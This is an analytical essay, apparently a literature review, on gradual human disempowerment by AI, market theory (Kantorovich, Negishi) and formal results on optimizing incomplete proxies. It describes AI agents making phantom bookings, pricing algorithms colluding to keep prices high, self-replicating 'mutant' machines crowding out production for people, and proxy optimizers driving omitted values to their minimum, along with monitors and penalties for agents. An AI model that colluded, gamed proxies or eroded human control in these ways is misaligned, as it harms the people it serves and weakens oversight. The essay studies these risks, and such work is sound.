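Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have a good reason to control their own systems, since an unreliable system costs its owner money. That incentive helps less in the valley, where the river runs dry even though every farmer controls his pumps. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI to worsen problems such as inequality and concentrated power, and they leave these to public policy, so the counterargument depends on how well and how quickly policy works.

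### Four things that have to go right

Correction can supply a missing value only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone can trace it to the systems or rules that cause it.
3. Someone who knows the cause has the authority to change it.
4. That person acts before the harm becomes irreversible.

If each of the four conditions independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, people would correct only about two-thirds of harms ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$).

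Noticing what an AI system misses takes skill as well as attention. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital where junior radiologists learn from scans annotated by an AI system, while senior ones lose skills they no longer use. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from their confirmations. Fewer and fewer people can catch the errors it misses. The hospital is hypothetical, but the paper also mentions pilots, whose flying skills can decline if they rely heavily on autopilot.

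Another of their scenarios shows why tracing is hard. On a Friday evening in 2027, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Tables sit empty in restaurants that are listed as full. Diners notice the problem immediately, but an engineer looking for a bug won't find one, because every system has met its objective.

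A court in the valley would face a similar problem. If a judge asks whether the village well would have survived without one particular farm's pumping, the answer is no for each of the 10,000 farms. Legislators can avoid this problem by requiring permits for all of them, but first they have to notice that the farms are draining the well together.

The people who notice and trace a harm may have no authority over its cause. If the river crosses a border, perhaps nobody has enough authority. People can also give up their authority, as the boards in Critch's story did when they cancelled their meetings with their automated chief executives.

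The last condition is a race between delays. If $T$ is the time until the harm becomes irreversible, people succeed only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{trace}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T.$$

Suppose a harm doubles every six months and becomes permanent at 64 times its present size. That takes six doublings, so $T$ is three years. If people take six months to notice the harm, a year to trace it, and another year to decide and act, they correct it six months before it becomes permanent. If the harm doubles every three months instead, $T$ falls to eighteen months, and the same correction comes a year too late. Trivedi and colleagues expect such mismatches because developers can change an AI system in days, while skills, routines and laws change over weeks, months or years.

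People can improve their chances by acting early, for example by requiring a permit before anyone installs a pump. They can also keep correcting a system, and a formal result shows that repeatedly updating its objective can work under certain conditions. But both remedies assume that the people making the corrections stay in charge.

### Why institutions respond to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states respond to people partly because of explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human labour and thought. That dependence gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. As AI takes over the work, that reason disappears, and the explicit controls weaken too. No AI system has to seize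 power or disobey an order for this to happen.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. People can influence what the economy produces mainly because employers pay them. If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all cognitive work, wages fall, and household spending falls too unless governments redistribute on a scale never tried before. Strikes also lose their force, and an industry that many people refuse to work for can hire AI workers instead.

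Kulveit and colleagues expect the competitive pressure that drove Critch's production web, and they add several other pressures. Companies can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people learn it, which speeds its decline.

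In the milder outcome, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. This is the weakest part of the paper, because it doesn't establish who would pay for all this activity if it served no human purpose. It mentions that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. But if people own the systems and the systems serve their owners, Christiano's reply to Critch still applies, and the owners can spend the proceeds on what they want. That would leave serious inequality, which is different from a loss of human control.

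The argument about culture concerns what people believe and want, and therefore what they notice. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now create ideas and pass them on. A small example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly. The harm was slight, but the persona spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. If such material spread faster, people would also have less time to learn which kinds to distrust.

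Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials can interpret a cruel rule leniently, soldiers can refuse to fire, and a ruler who antagonizes too many people risks a revolt. If AI systems generate most tax revenue and staff the police and army, a government can ignore its citizens with less risk, much as some states funded by oil already do. Elections might continue even as politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones.

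The obvious reply is that these institutions check one another. For example, voters can make the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that such a repair shifts the burden to other institutions. The income restores people's spending, but it makes citizens depend on a government that used to depend on their taxes. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control makes the state more vulnerable to whoever shapes their opinions. Companies can also influence several institutions at once, as the tobacco industry did when it used its money to sway both legislation and public attitudes.

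This objection is serious because it explains how all six channels could fail for the same reason, but it doesn't show that they will. Pensioners do little paid work yet have considerable political influence in many democracies, so a group can keep its influence after losing its economic usefulness. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and nobody has seen a society in which almost everyone is economically unnecessary. The paper acknowledges this difficulty when it says that it is hard to recognize how much institutions' reliance on people matters, because we have never seen institutions without it.

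Its own remedies are modest. It suggests measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. It expects limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a limit the more money it costs them. It also proposes AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. A model by Annie Liang, which Hadfield and Koh summarize, gives some reason for caution about such delegates. In her model, AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf among an unlimited number of other clones. When enough qualities matter in a partner, small errors in how the clones represent people leave a person better off meeting just two candidates herself.

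### A society that fights back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the people in such scenarios are implausibly passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas past societies have also produced feedback that slowed or redirected a technology. He identifies several mechanisms that could do the same with AI.

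One form of human coordination is organized resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the loom-breakers were. He also expects resistance in private life. According to the psychological theory of reactance, people who feel they are losing a valued freedom try to win it back, so someone raised or managed by an AI system might come to resent it. Others would defend the technology because they had grown attached to their AI companions or depended on AI companies for their jobs.

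Institutions can also send AI development in different directions. In 1846, Britain's Gauge Act settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and early decisions about AI could be as hard to undo. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide. He calls it a "social singularity" when people's expectation of transformative AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before it arrives. If that happened, predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

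He is right that resistance deserves more attention than it gets in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but he overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state's attempts to restrain the economy can backfire, and they suggest that AI-assisted police could predict and stop protests.

The historical cases don't settle the matter either. The loom-breakers noticed what was happening to them and traced it to a machine, but they lacked the authority to stop it, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He adds that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it opposed, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee an escape from the next one. His mechanisms make a smooth decline less likely without making a good outcome much more likely, because a society can fight bitterly over AI and still fail to protect things it values, such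 as a river.

### Three proposals for stronger correction

If human coordination is too slow or too easily bypassed, people might strengthen it. Of three recent proposals, one focuses on speed, one on the loss of information about values, and one on enforcement.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that people often can't oversee agents in real time when those agents make thousands of decisions in an instant. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. They propose putting AI agents in a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the human economy. Agents might trade in their own currency, for example, while people oversee its exchange for ordinary money. If the agents' markets crashed, the damage would spread less easily, and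 people would have more time to act.

The proposal also changes whose values the market registers. Each user's agent would receive the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Suppose that two assistants want the same hotel room for their users. One could give way in return for a payment, then spend it on something its user wanted more. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test" gives a standard for fairness here. If user $i$ ends up with resources $x_i$ and unspent currency $m_i$, the outcome passes when

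$$u_i(x_i, m_i) \ge u_i(x_j, m_j) \quad \text{for all } i, j,$$

so that nobody would rather have someone else's share. Equal budgets would prevent rich users from simply outbidding poor ones, although better agents would still bargain better and people without agents would need some other way to take part. A wall around the sandbox is also hard to build, because no single actor controls how far agents trade outside it.

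Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, focus more on how values change as they pass up through institutions. For example, a person wants meaningful connection with friends, but the recommendation system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and the market responds to quarterly revenue. By that stage, the information no longer distinguishes a happy user from a compulsive one. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how it relates to their other values, as well as which option they chose.

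In one existing method, a language model asks people how a chatbot should respond to, say, a Christian girl considering an abortion, then helps them move from slogans to the considerations behind their answers. Participants judge whether someone becomes wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation, and an algorithm combines these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

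Edelman and colleagues would use such models in markets and government. An AI intermediary could bargain for thousands of customers at once and pay a fitness company according to its members' lasting vitality instead of the number of memberships it sells. AI representatives with detailed models of what citizens value could also negotiate limits on a new infrastructure project before it displaced anyone. Both uses would let people act sooner and preserve information that is lost in prices. But paying for measured vitality gives the company a new target to exploit, so Christiano's worry about proxies applies here too. Edelman and colleagues accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and they list how to measure benefit in ways that resist manipulation among their open questions.

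Enforcement is the subject of Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*. They want rules that work whatever an agent's internal goals are. A public "manifest" lists what agents may not do, one program watches their actions and messages for violations, and another imposes penalties. In a simple version, an agent moves from active to warned to suspended as its violations mount, and it can return to active status by behaving well. The penalties work like a tax on pollution, in that they make an agent bear a cost it would otherwise impose on others. If $u_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s payoff from a set of actions $a$, the institution changes it to

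$$u_i^I(a) = u_i(a) - S_i(a),$$

where $S_i(a)$ is the penalty for breaking a rule. If the penalty exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule on its own, obeying becomes each agent's best choice as long as the others obey.

That calculation assumes the monitor catches every violation. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain to deter an agent that cares about its average payoff. Pierucci and colleagues rely entirely on formal penalties because AI agents may lack the guilt and concern for reputation that keep many people honest.

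Such a system could protect the river very effectively. It could add up the water that all the farms take, trace a breach, and suspend pumps within seconds. But the monitor detects only what the manifest forbids, so somebody still has to know about the herons and have the authority to add them to the manifest. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their approach transfers the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions.

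### The facts in dispute

The most measurable disagreement is about time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI over decades, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect any firm or country that waits for human oversight to lose out to competitors. Researchers could compare how quickly AI-related harms grow with how long people take to find an effective remedy after the first sign of harm. A short average delay would be only partly reassuring, because one slow correction can be enough to lose an aquifer.

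It is unclear whether people who supervise AI systems can still find errors after years of not doing the work themselves. Programmers who review AI-written code already provide some evidence. The counterargument's first condition still holds if these programmers remain able to catch mistakes. But if their ability declines as the code becomes more reliable, rare errors could go unnoticed for a long time.

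The two sides also disagree about whether the channels compensate for one another. On the optimistic view, people who lose bargaining power at work turn to courts and elections, and those respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to spread, because companies that need fewer workers can spend their gains on lobbying and persuasion. Researchers could check which happens more often by comparing countries and industries that automate at different speeds.

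The hardest fact to establish is how much governments' concern for their citizens depends on needing those citizens' work and taxes. If it comes mostly from constitutions, habit and decency, people could stop working and keep their authority over AI systems. But voting may lose its influence if governments care mostly out of need, and by then people would have few other ways to object.

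## Economic theory on when many local optimizers act as one

Prices can combine the conflicting targets of an economy's systems into one under the right conditions. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, mathematicians and economists worked out when firms that pursue only their own profit jointly maximize a single quantity. Their theorems also identify that quantity, so we can check which values it omits.

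### From plywood to a fully automated economy

In 1938, engineers from the Soviet plywood trust asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to get the most output from their equipment. He treated this as a problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints, and in 1939 he published a small book on such problems (Boldyrev 2024, *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century*). Mathematicians now call the method linear programming.

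The solution includes a number for each scarce resource, which Western economists later called its shadow price. It is how much the best achievable result would improve if one more unit of the resource were available. If another hour on a peeling machine would let the trust make 5 roubles' worth of additional plywood, the hour has a shadow price of 5 roubles, even if nobody has ever bought or sold time on that machine.

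Kantorovich (1975) explained why he wanted such numbers in his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*. No government could plan a whole economy "up to the last nail", so local managers had to make many of the decisions. The planners' problem was to ensure that choices that were good for the whole economy were also profitable for those managers.

The computer scientist David McAllester applied the idea in July 2026 to an economy in which no person works in production or management. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, process $k$ runs at a rate $z_k \ge 0$, using up some commodities and producing others, and nature supplies an endowment of things like land. The net production of commodity $i$ is

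$$x_i = \text{Endow}_i + \sum_k z_k(\text{Out}_{k,i} - \text{In}_{k,i}),$$

which can't be negative. Consumers buy whatever production doesn't use up, at prices $p_i$ that make them want exactly the amount on offer. Some commodities, such as engines that all go into cars, never reach consumers, and McAllester sets their $p_i$ to zero. The economy's purpose is to maximize price-weighted consumption, $\sum_i p_i x_i$.

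Production is "first-order optimal" if no small feasible change in the rates would increase this sum at current prices. According to the theorem, that is true exactly when there are shadow prices $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for the commodities that never reach consumers, such that

$$\sum_i (p_i + \lambda_i)(\text{Out}_{k,i} - \text{In}_{k,i}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if process } k \text{ is active,} \\ \le 0 & \text{if it is idle.} \end{cases}$$

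In words, every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Although optimality is a property of the whole economy, each condition concerns a single process, so a firm can check its own condition without knowing what any other firm produces.

Kantorovich seems to get too much credit for the economic case for free markets. McAllester notes that people generally credit him with showing that a free market is the most efficient way to organize production. But Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, said that Kantorovich had not gone far into using prices to decentralize decisions, and Boldyrev reports that some researchers denied that the 1939 book proved a duality theorem at all. Kantorovich insisted that socialist planning was uniquely suited to his methods. Koopmans, who shared the Nobel Prize with him, thought the mathematics was the same for planners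 and markets. If Koopmans was right, a market fails to account for the same things as a planner with the same objective.

### Bread and cars

Suppose an economy has 12 units of energy. A baker can turn 1 unit of energy into a loaf of bread, which sells for 3. A steelmaker can turn 2 units of energy into 1 unit of steel, and a carmaker can turn that steel into a car, which sells for 8. These prices stay fixed however much the economy produces.

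If all the energy goes into bread, the economy makes 12 loaves worth 36. If it all goes into cars, the economy makes 6 cars worth 48, which is the best it can do. One more unit of energy would then make half a car, worth 4, so the shadow price of energy is 4. The shadow price of steel is 8. At these prices the steelmaker and the carmaker break even, while a baker would pay 4 for energy to make a loaf that sells for 3. The theorem's conditions hold, and the economy makes the 6 cars without any firm calculating the total of 48.

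In a 1960 talk that Boldyrev quotes, Kantorovich compared a chain hung by its ends with a slide built for the fastest descent. The chain settles into a particular curve whether or not the person holding it knows the mathematics, but the slide has the right curve only if its designer does. The planning Kantorovich wanted was like the slide, whereas a competitive market is more like the chain.

Now suppose that making a unit of steel does 3 worth of harm to the lungs of people nearby, and nobody pays for it. Net of this harm, the six cars are worth only $48 - 18 = 30$, so bread would be better. But no firm has a reason to change, because the steelmaker and the carmaker still break even and a baker would still lose 1 on every loaf. An auditor checking each firm's books would find nothing wrong, because the harm isn't recorded in them.

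The government could correct this with a tax of 3 on each unit of steel. Carmakers can pay at most 8 for steel, which after tax leaves 5 for two units of energy, or 2.5 each. Bakers can pay 3, so they get the energy. The table below shows the profit on one unit of each process before and after the tax.

| Process | No tax (energy 4, steel 8) | Tax of 3 per steel (energy 3, steel 8) |
|---|---|---|
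| Bake a loaf | 3 − 4 = −1, idle | 3 − 3 = 0, active |
| Make steel | 8 − 8 = 0, active | 8 − 6 − 3 = −1, idle |
| Build a car | 8 − 8 = 0, active | 8 − 8 = 0, idle |

The economy now makes 12 loaves, though no firm has learned anything about lungs. The official who set the tax only needed to know that the harm per unit of steel, $h$, was greater than 2, which is far less than a sovereign's knowledge of human values. Cars are worth $48 - 6h$, which is less than 36 whenever $h$ is greater than 2, and any tax greater than 2 stops steel production.

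However, correcting one omission can make things worse if there are others, which economists call the problem of the second best. Suppose baking a loaf also does 1.5 of unpriced harm. The 12 loaves are then worth only $36 - 18 = 18$, so the steel tax has moved the economy from an outcome worth 30 to one worth 18. If the government taxed both harms, production would move back to cars.

This is about the best support economic theory gives to the completeness claim, that good results require values as full as a sovereign's. If people steer an optimizer away from one omitted harm, it may move straight to another. But the official in this example needs to know only about the harms done by the processes that compete for energy, not about friendship or fair trials.

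### The welfare theorem and Negishi's weights

Maximizing the value of sales isn't the same as making people's lives go well. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome if everything people care about has a market, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and supply matches demand. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could become better off, by their own preferences, without somebody else becoming worse off.

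*The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) gives a short proof. Suppose the economy could produce some alternative that would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's goods in the alternative must cost more than her present ones, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as their present ones, because anyone who could be equally well off for less money would have spent the difference on something better. So at current prices, the alternative is worth more in total than what the economy makes now. But profit-maximizing firms already make the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy can't produce the alternative.

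The proof assumes little about people, mainly that each of them would always prefer some small change. The second welfare theorem, a converse, implies that a market could reach almost any efficient outcome if the government first redistributed wealth suitably. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) notes that this second theorem assumes convexity, which rules out, among other things, production that becomes more efficient as it expands.

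An economy usually has many efficient outcomes, and the first theorem doesn't identify a quantity that the market maximizes. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, did that. He proved that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i U_i(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{\text{marginal utility of income for person } i}.$$

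Here $U_i(x_i)$ is person $i$'s satisfaction from the goods $x_i$, and the marginal utility of income is the extra satisfaction they would get from one more dollar. Negishi assumed that satisfaction increases with consumption, but not at an increasing rate, and that production has no increasing returns to scale.

A dollar usually matters more to a poor person, so the poor get smaller weights. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, as economists often assume, the weights are proportional to spending. Someone who spends \$200,000 a year counts 20 times as much as someone who spends \$10,000. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the principle as "one dollar one vote".

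Negishi's result is the closest thing in economics to a proof that many self-interested agents form one optimizer. The optimizer maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, but its goal isn't fixed, because the weights depend on prices, and *Yquilibrium* (2023) points out that the prices depend on the weights in turn. Suppose a flood closes a road and destroys Ana's orchard, her only source of income. Suppliers will find other routes to their customers, much as a thermostat corrects a change in temperature. But nothing in the market restores Ana's income. The market reaches the maximum of a new sum, in which her utility has much less weight.

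### What the market's objective leaves out

The objective left out the harm to the lungs of the steelmaker's neighbours because clean air had no price. Hammond suggests treating such externalities as symptoms of missing markets. If polluters paid, for each unit of pollution, the total damage that one more unit does to everyone, pollution would become another good with a price, and the welfare theorem would apply again. Economists call this charge a Pigou price, after Arthur Pigou. The tax of 3 on steel was an example.

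Pigou prices are hard to set because only the neighbours know how much they value clean air. If they have to contribute to its cost, each can save money by claiming not to care. Another difficulty, which Hammond credits to David Starrett, is mathematical and arises when damage stops growing because nothing is left to damage. If ten tonnes of effluent kill every fish in a river, an eleventh does no further harm to fish, so its Pigou price is zero. A government that adjusted the price in small steps could leave the river dead forever, even though everyone would prefer to restore it. Hammond thinks such cases call for direct limits on quantities.

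The objective also gives no weight to people without money. Hammond imagines a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. That outcome is Pareto efficient if no slave could gain without a loss to the dictator or another slave. An outcome in which people starve can also be Pareto efficient, if they could not be fed without a loss to someone else.

This matters more in a fully automated economy, because nobody earns wages. In the bread and cars example before the tax, the firms break even, so all 48 from sales goes to whoever owns the energy (12 units at 4 each). If one family owns all the energy, the economy makes whatever that family wants. McAllester sets fairness aside but remarks that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone received the same basic income. No efficiency theorem guarantees such an income, so people would have to arrange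 it through politics.

Future people can't buy anything now. Hammond notes that a complete set of markets would require people to trade today on behalf of their unborn great-grandchildren. A forest owner might preserve the forest in the hope of selling it later, which protects future people's interests to some extent. But economic models often give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Koopmans mentions that Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory of optimal growth, rejected this kind of discounting on ethical grounds.

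Many other markets are missing because they would be too expensive to run. People can't buy insurance against every possible misfortune, for example. Hammond suspects that administering a complete system of markets would use up almost all the world's resources. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz's *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986) showed that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, market outcomes are generally inefficient, even by a standard that takes those limits as given. Well-chosen taxes or subsidies could usually make some people better off and nobody worse off.

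In practice, someone has to identify those taxes and pay to administer them. Hammond argues that when a market fails because of transaction costs, we shouldn't blame it unless some other system would do better after counting that system's own costs. This seems a fair standard for human coordination too, since courts and regulators also cost money and lack information.

Even when a market exists, people may buy things that aren't good for them. Governments ban some drugs and require children to attend school because they don't believe people always choose well. If AI systems manipulated buyers, as in Christiano's scenario, the market would satisfy the manipulated wants as efficiently as any others.

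Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme failure in a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster, and the market can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. Prices then fail to direct resources away from the mutants, which take over in every stable equilibrium. The machines end up making only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

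This resembles Critch's production web, and it partly answers Christiano's question about why companies would keep producing if their owners got nothing in return. In the model, machines that serve nobody survive because the market can't reliably identify them. The result therefore depends on how well people can inspect the machines they buy.

### Two farms and one aquifer

Nearly all the markets so far have maximized something, even if it was the wrong thing. Drexler raised the prisoner's dilemma as an objection to treating many services as one agent. It shows that agents can each optimize successfully and still fail to maximize any sensible joint objective. Suppose two farms share an aquifer and face the same payoffs as before, with light pumping as cooperation and heavy pumping as defection. Both pump heavily and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both pumped lightly.

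Negishi showed that the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, but no positive weights on the two farms' earnings make heavy pumping by both a maximum. With weights $a$ and $b$, heavy pumping by both scores $a + b$, while light pumping by both scores $3a + 3b$. Any other measure that goes up whenever both farms are better off will also rank light pumping by both higher.

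The farms do maximize a quantity together, but it is highest where their combined earnings are lowest. Suppose the pair gets a score of 0 if both pump lightly, 2 if one pumps heavily and 3 if both do. The first farm to switch to heavy pumping raises its earnings by 2, from 3 to 5, and the second raises its earnings by 1, from 0 to 1, so each farm's gain equals the increase in the score. Game theorists call such a score a potential. Whichever way the farms start, they both end up pumping heavily, where the potential is highest.

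The aquifer therefore satisfies the direction claim, that a group pushes the world consistently towards some result. But the direction doesn't come from a hidden goal, and a small intervention can change it. If a regulator charges more than 2 for heavy pumping, light pumping becomes the better choice for each farm, whatever the other does.

The welfare theorem doesn't apply to the farms because the water has no price and each farm is big enough to affect the other directly. AI systems might be able to solve the problem without a regulator. Hadfield and Koh cite a result by Moshe Tennenholtz about programs that can read each other's source code. Each farm could run a program that pumps lightly if the other farm's program is identical to it, and pumps heavily otherwise. Neither farm could then gain by switching to a different program.

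But cooperation among AI systems can be bad for everyone else. Two petrol stations that keep undercutting each other are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and drivers benefit from the lower prices. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level when they compete repeatedly. This solves the sellers' dilemma, but buyers pay more. So we can't assume that a collection of AI systems becomes safer, or more dangerous, as it gets better at maximizing a joint objective.

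### How far a static, linear result reaches

Kantorovich's theorem describes an economy that has come to rest. It doesn't show that an economy would reach that state or return to it after a disturbance. McAllester expects a fully automated economy to move by small steps towards higher price-weighted consumption, with prices remeasured along the way. He acknowledges that such a process can stop where no small step would help but a larger change would. Products that nobody has offered to consumers yet are a particular problem, because their price in his model is zero and the first-order test therefore leaves out what people would pay for them.

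The theorem also takes prices as given at each point, but in a real economy they respond to production. Suppose $n$ cars now sell for $10 - n$ each, and bread still sells for 3. Small competing firms will move energy between the two until a car sells for twice as much as a loaf, since it uses twice the energy. They will then make 4 cars, which sell for 6 each, and 4 loaves, for total sales of 36.

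A single company that controlled all the energy could earn more by making only 2 cars, selling them for 8 each, and baking 8 loaves, for total sales of 40. But buyers would pay up to 44 for everything the competing firms make, and only up to 42 for what the single company makes. Competing firms therefore serve buyers better, even though they don't maximize sales, as long as each firm is too small to influence prices.

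Firms may not stay small if larger production is more efficient. Koopmans regarded such increasing returns to scale as the most conspicuous limitation of the linear model, because they undermine competition. Software has them in an extreme form. Suppose a program for designing bridges costs 100 to develop and nothing to run. The efficient price of a use is zero, because one more use costs nothing, but at that price the developer never recovers the 100. If the developer charges more, some engineers who would have benefited will do without the program.

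AI systems are often expensive to train and cheap to copy, so this difficulty could apply to most of an automated economy. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could also improve with the data they generate as they work, which would lower a firm's costs further as it grew and tend to concentrate production in a few firms. Firms that large could influence prices, and then neither the first welfare theorem nor Negishi's result would apply.

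## Formal models of optimizing an incomplete objective

A market leaves out anything that has no price, but some omissions do little harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an omission must lead to a bad outcome. The paper models one robot working for one person, so its theorems don't directly describe an economy of task-limited systems, but the model is simple enough to extend to several systems.

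### A robot that knows part of what matters

In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about, such as clean air or free time. People's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. The attributes share limited resources, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. $C$ also increases with every attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

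The person can act only through the robot. She gives it a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and increases with each of them. The robot then moves the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose the proxy omits clean air, and air quality is still above its minimum. The robot could make the air slightly worse and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the world had not yet settled. Reaching the minimum needn't be a disaster, because air at its minimum quality might still be safe to breathe.

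Theorem 2 identifies when it is a disaster. It concerns the set of acceptable states,

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\},$$

and requires this set to be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every utility level $u$. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than $u$. Now choose any level $u$, however dreadful, any continuous and strictly increasing proxy that leaves something out, and any attribute it leaves out. If that attribute's floor is low enough, fully optimizing the proxy pushes people's utility down to $u$ or below. (If the proxy's score keeps fluctuating instead of settling, utility falls that low again and again.) The theorem is an "if and only if", so without compactness this guarantee of disaster fails for at least one proxy.

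The main half of the proof uses the same trade as Theorem 1. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor allows, the robot can start from that state, lower the unmentioned attribute a little, and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so a robot that pursues the highest score has to leave the acceptable set.

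An omission can also be harmless. Suppose people care about money $m$ and leisure $l$, with $U = m + l$ and a resource limit of $m + l \le 10$. A robot told only about money can trade away leisure forever, but utility stays at 10. The acceptable states form an endless strip, so they aren't compact. For an omission to do unlimited damage, the trades have to get worse as they go on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resources from a slight increase:

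$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

The acceptable states are compact if $U$ and $C$ are each a sum of one term per attribute, each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its attribute grows, and $\partial C / \partial s_i$ stays above some positive constant. Diminishing sensitivity is plausible for many goods, since a tenth car usually matters less to a family than the first.

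The theorem covers only proxies that keep rising, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat or to a single capped order, such as the one for the pink car. It might apply to an endless list of such orders.

### Four attributes of a news feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). Utility is $A + B + C + D$, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only $A$ and $B$ in the system's objective.

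To work the example by hand, suppose the feed starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, every floor is zero, and the system raises $A$ and $B$ together while $C$ and $D$ fall together.

| State $(A, B, C, D)$ | Proxy $A + B$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers see their proxy score rise throughout. Utility also rises at first, because the feed started with too little revenue and engagement. It reaches its highest possible value at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. After that, each gain in the proxy score harms people more than it helps them.

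The outcome depends heavily on the floors for $C$ and $D$. If a law kept both at 3 or above, the system would stop at about $(6.4, 6.4, 3, 3)$, where utility is 18.8. Any floor between 1 and 5 leaves people better off than they were at the start, and a floor of exactly 5 produces the best state. Lawmakers could therefore make this proxy work with two rules, if they knew which two attributes needed protection.

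Listing more attributes in the objective also helps. If the system gives equal weight to every listed attribute, utility ends at 10 with one attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. In a version with $L$ attributes, a system with $J$ of them listed reaches a fraction $\sqrt{J/L}$ of the best possible utility, so listing 25 out of 100 is enough for half. Utility falls gradually as attributes are left out because no attribute can drop below zero. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require attributes that can get far worse than people could tolerate, which seems realistic for some, such as a population's health.

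### Splitting the objective among several systems

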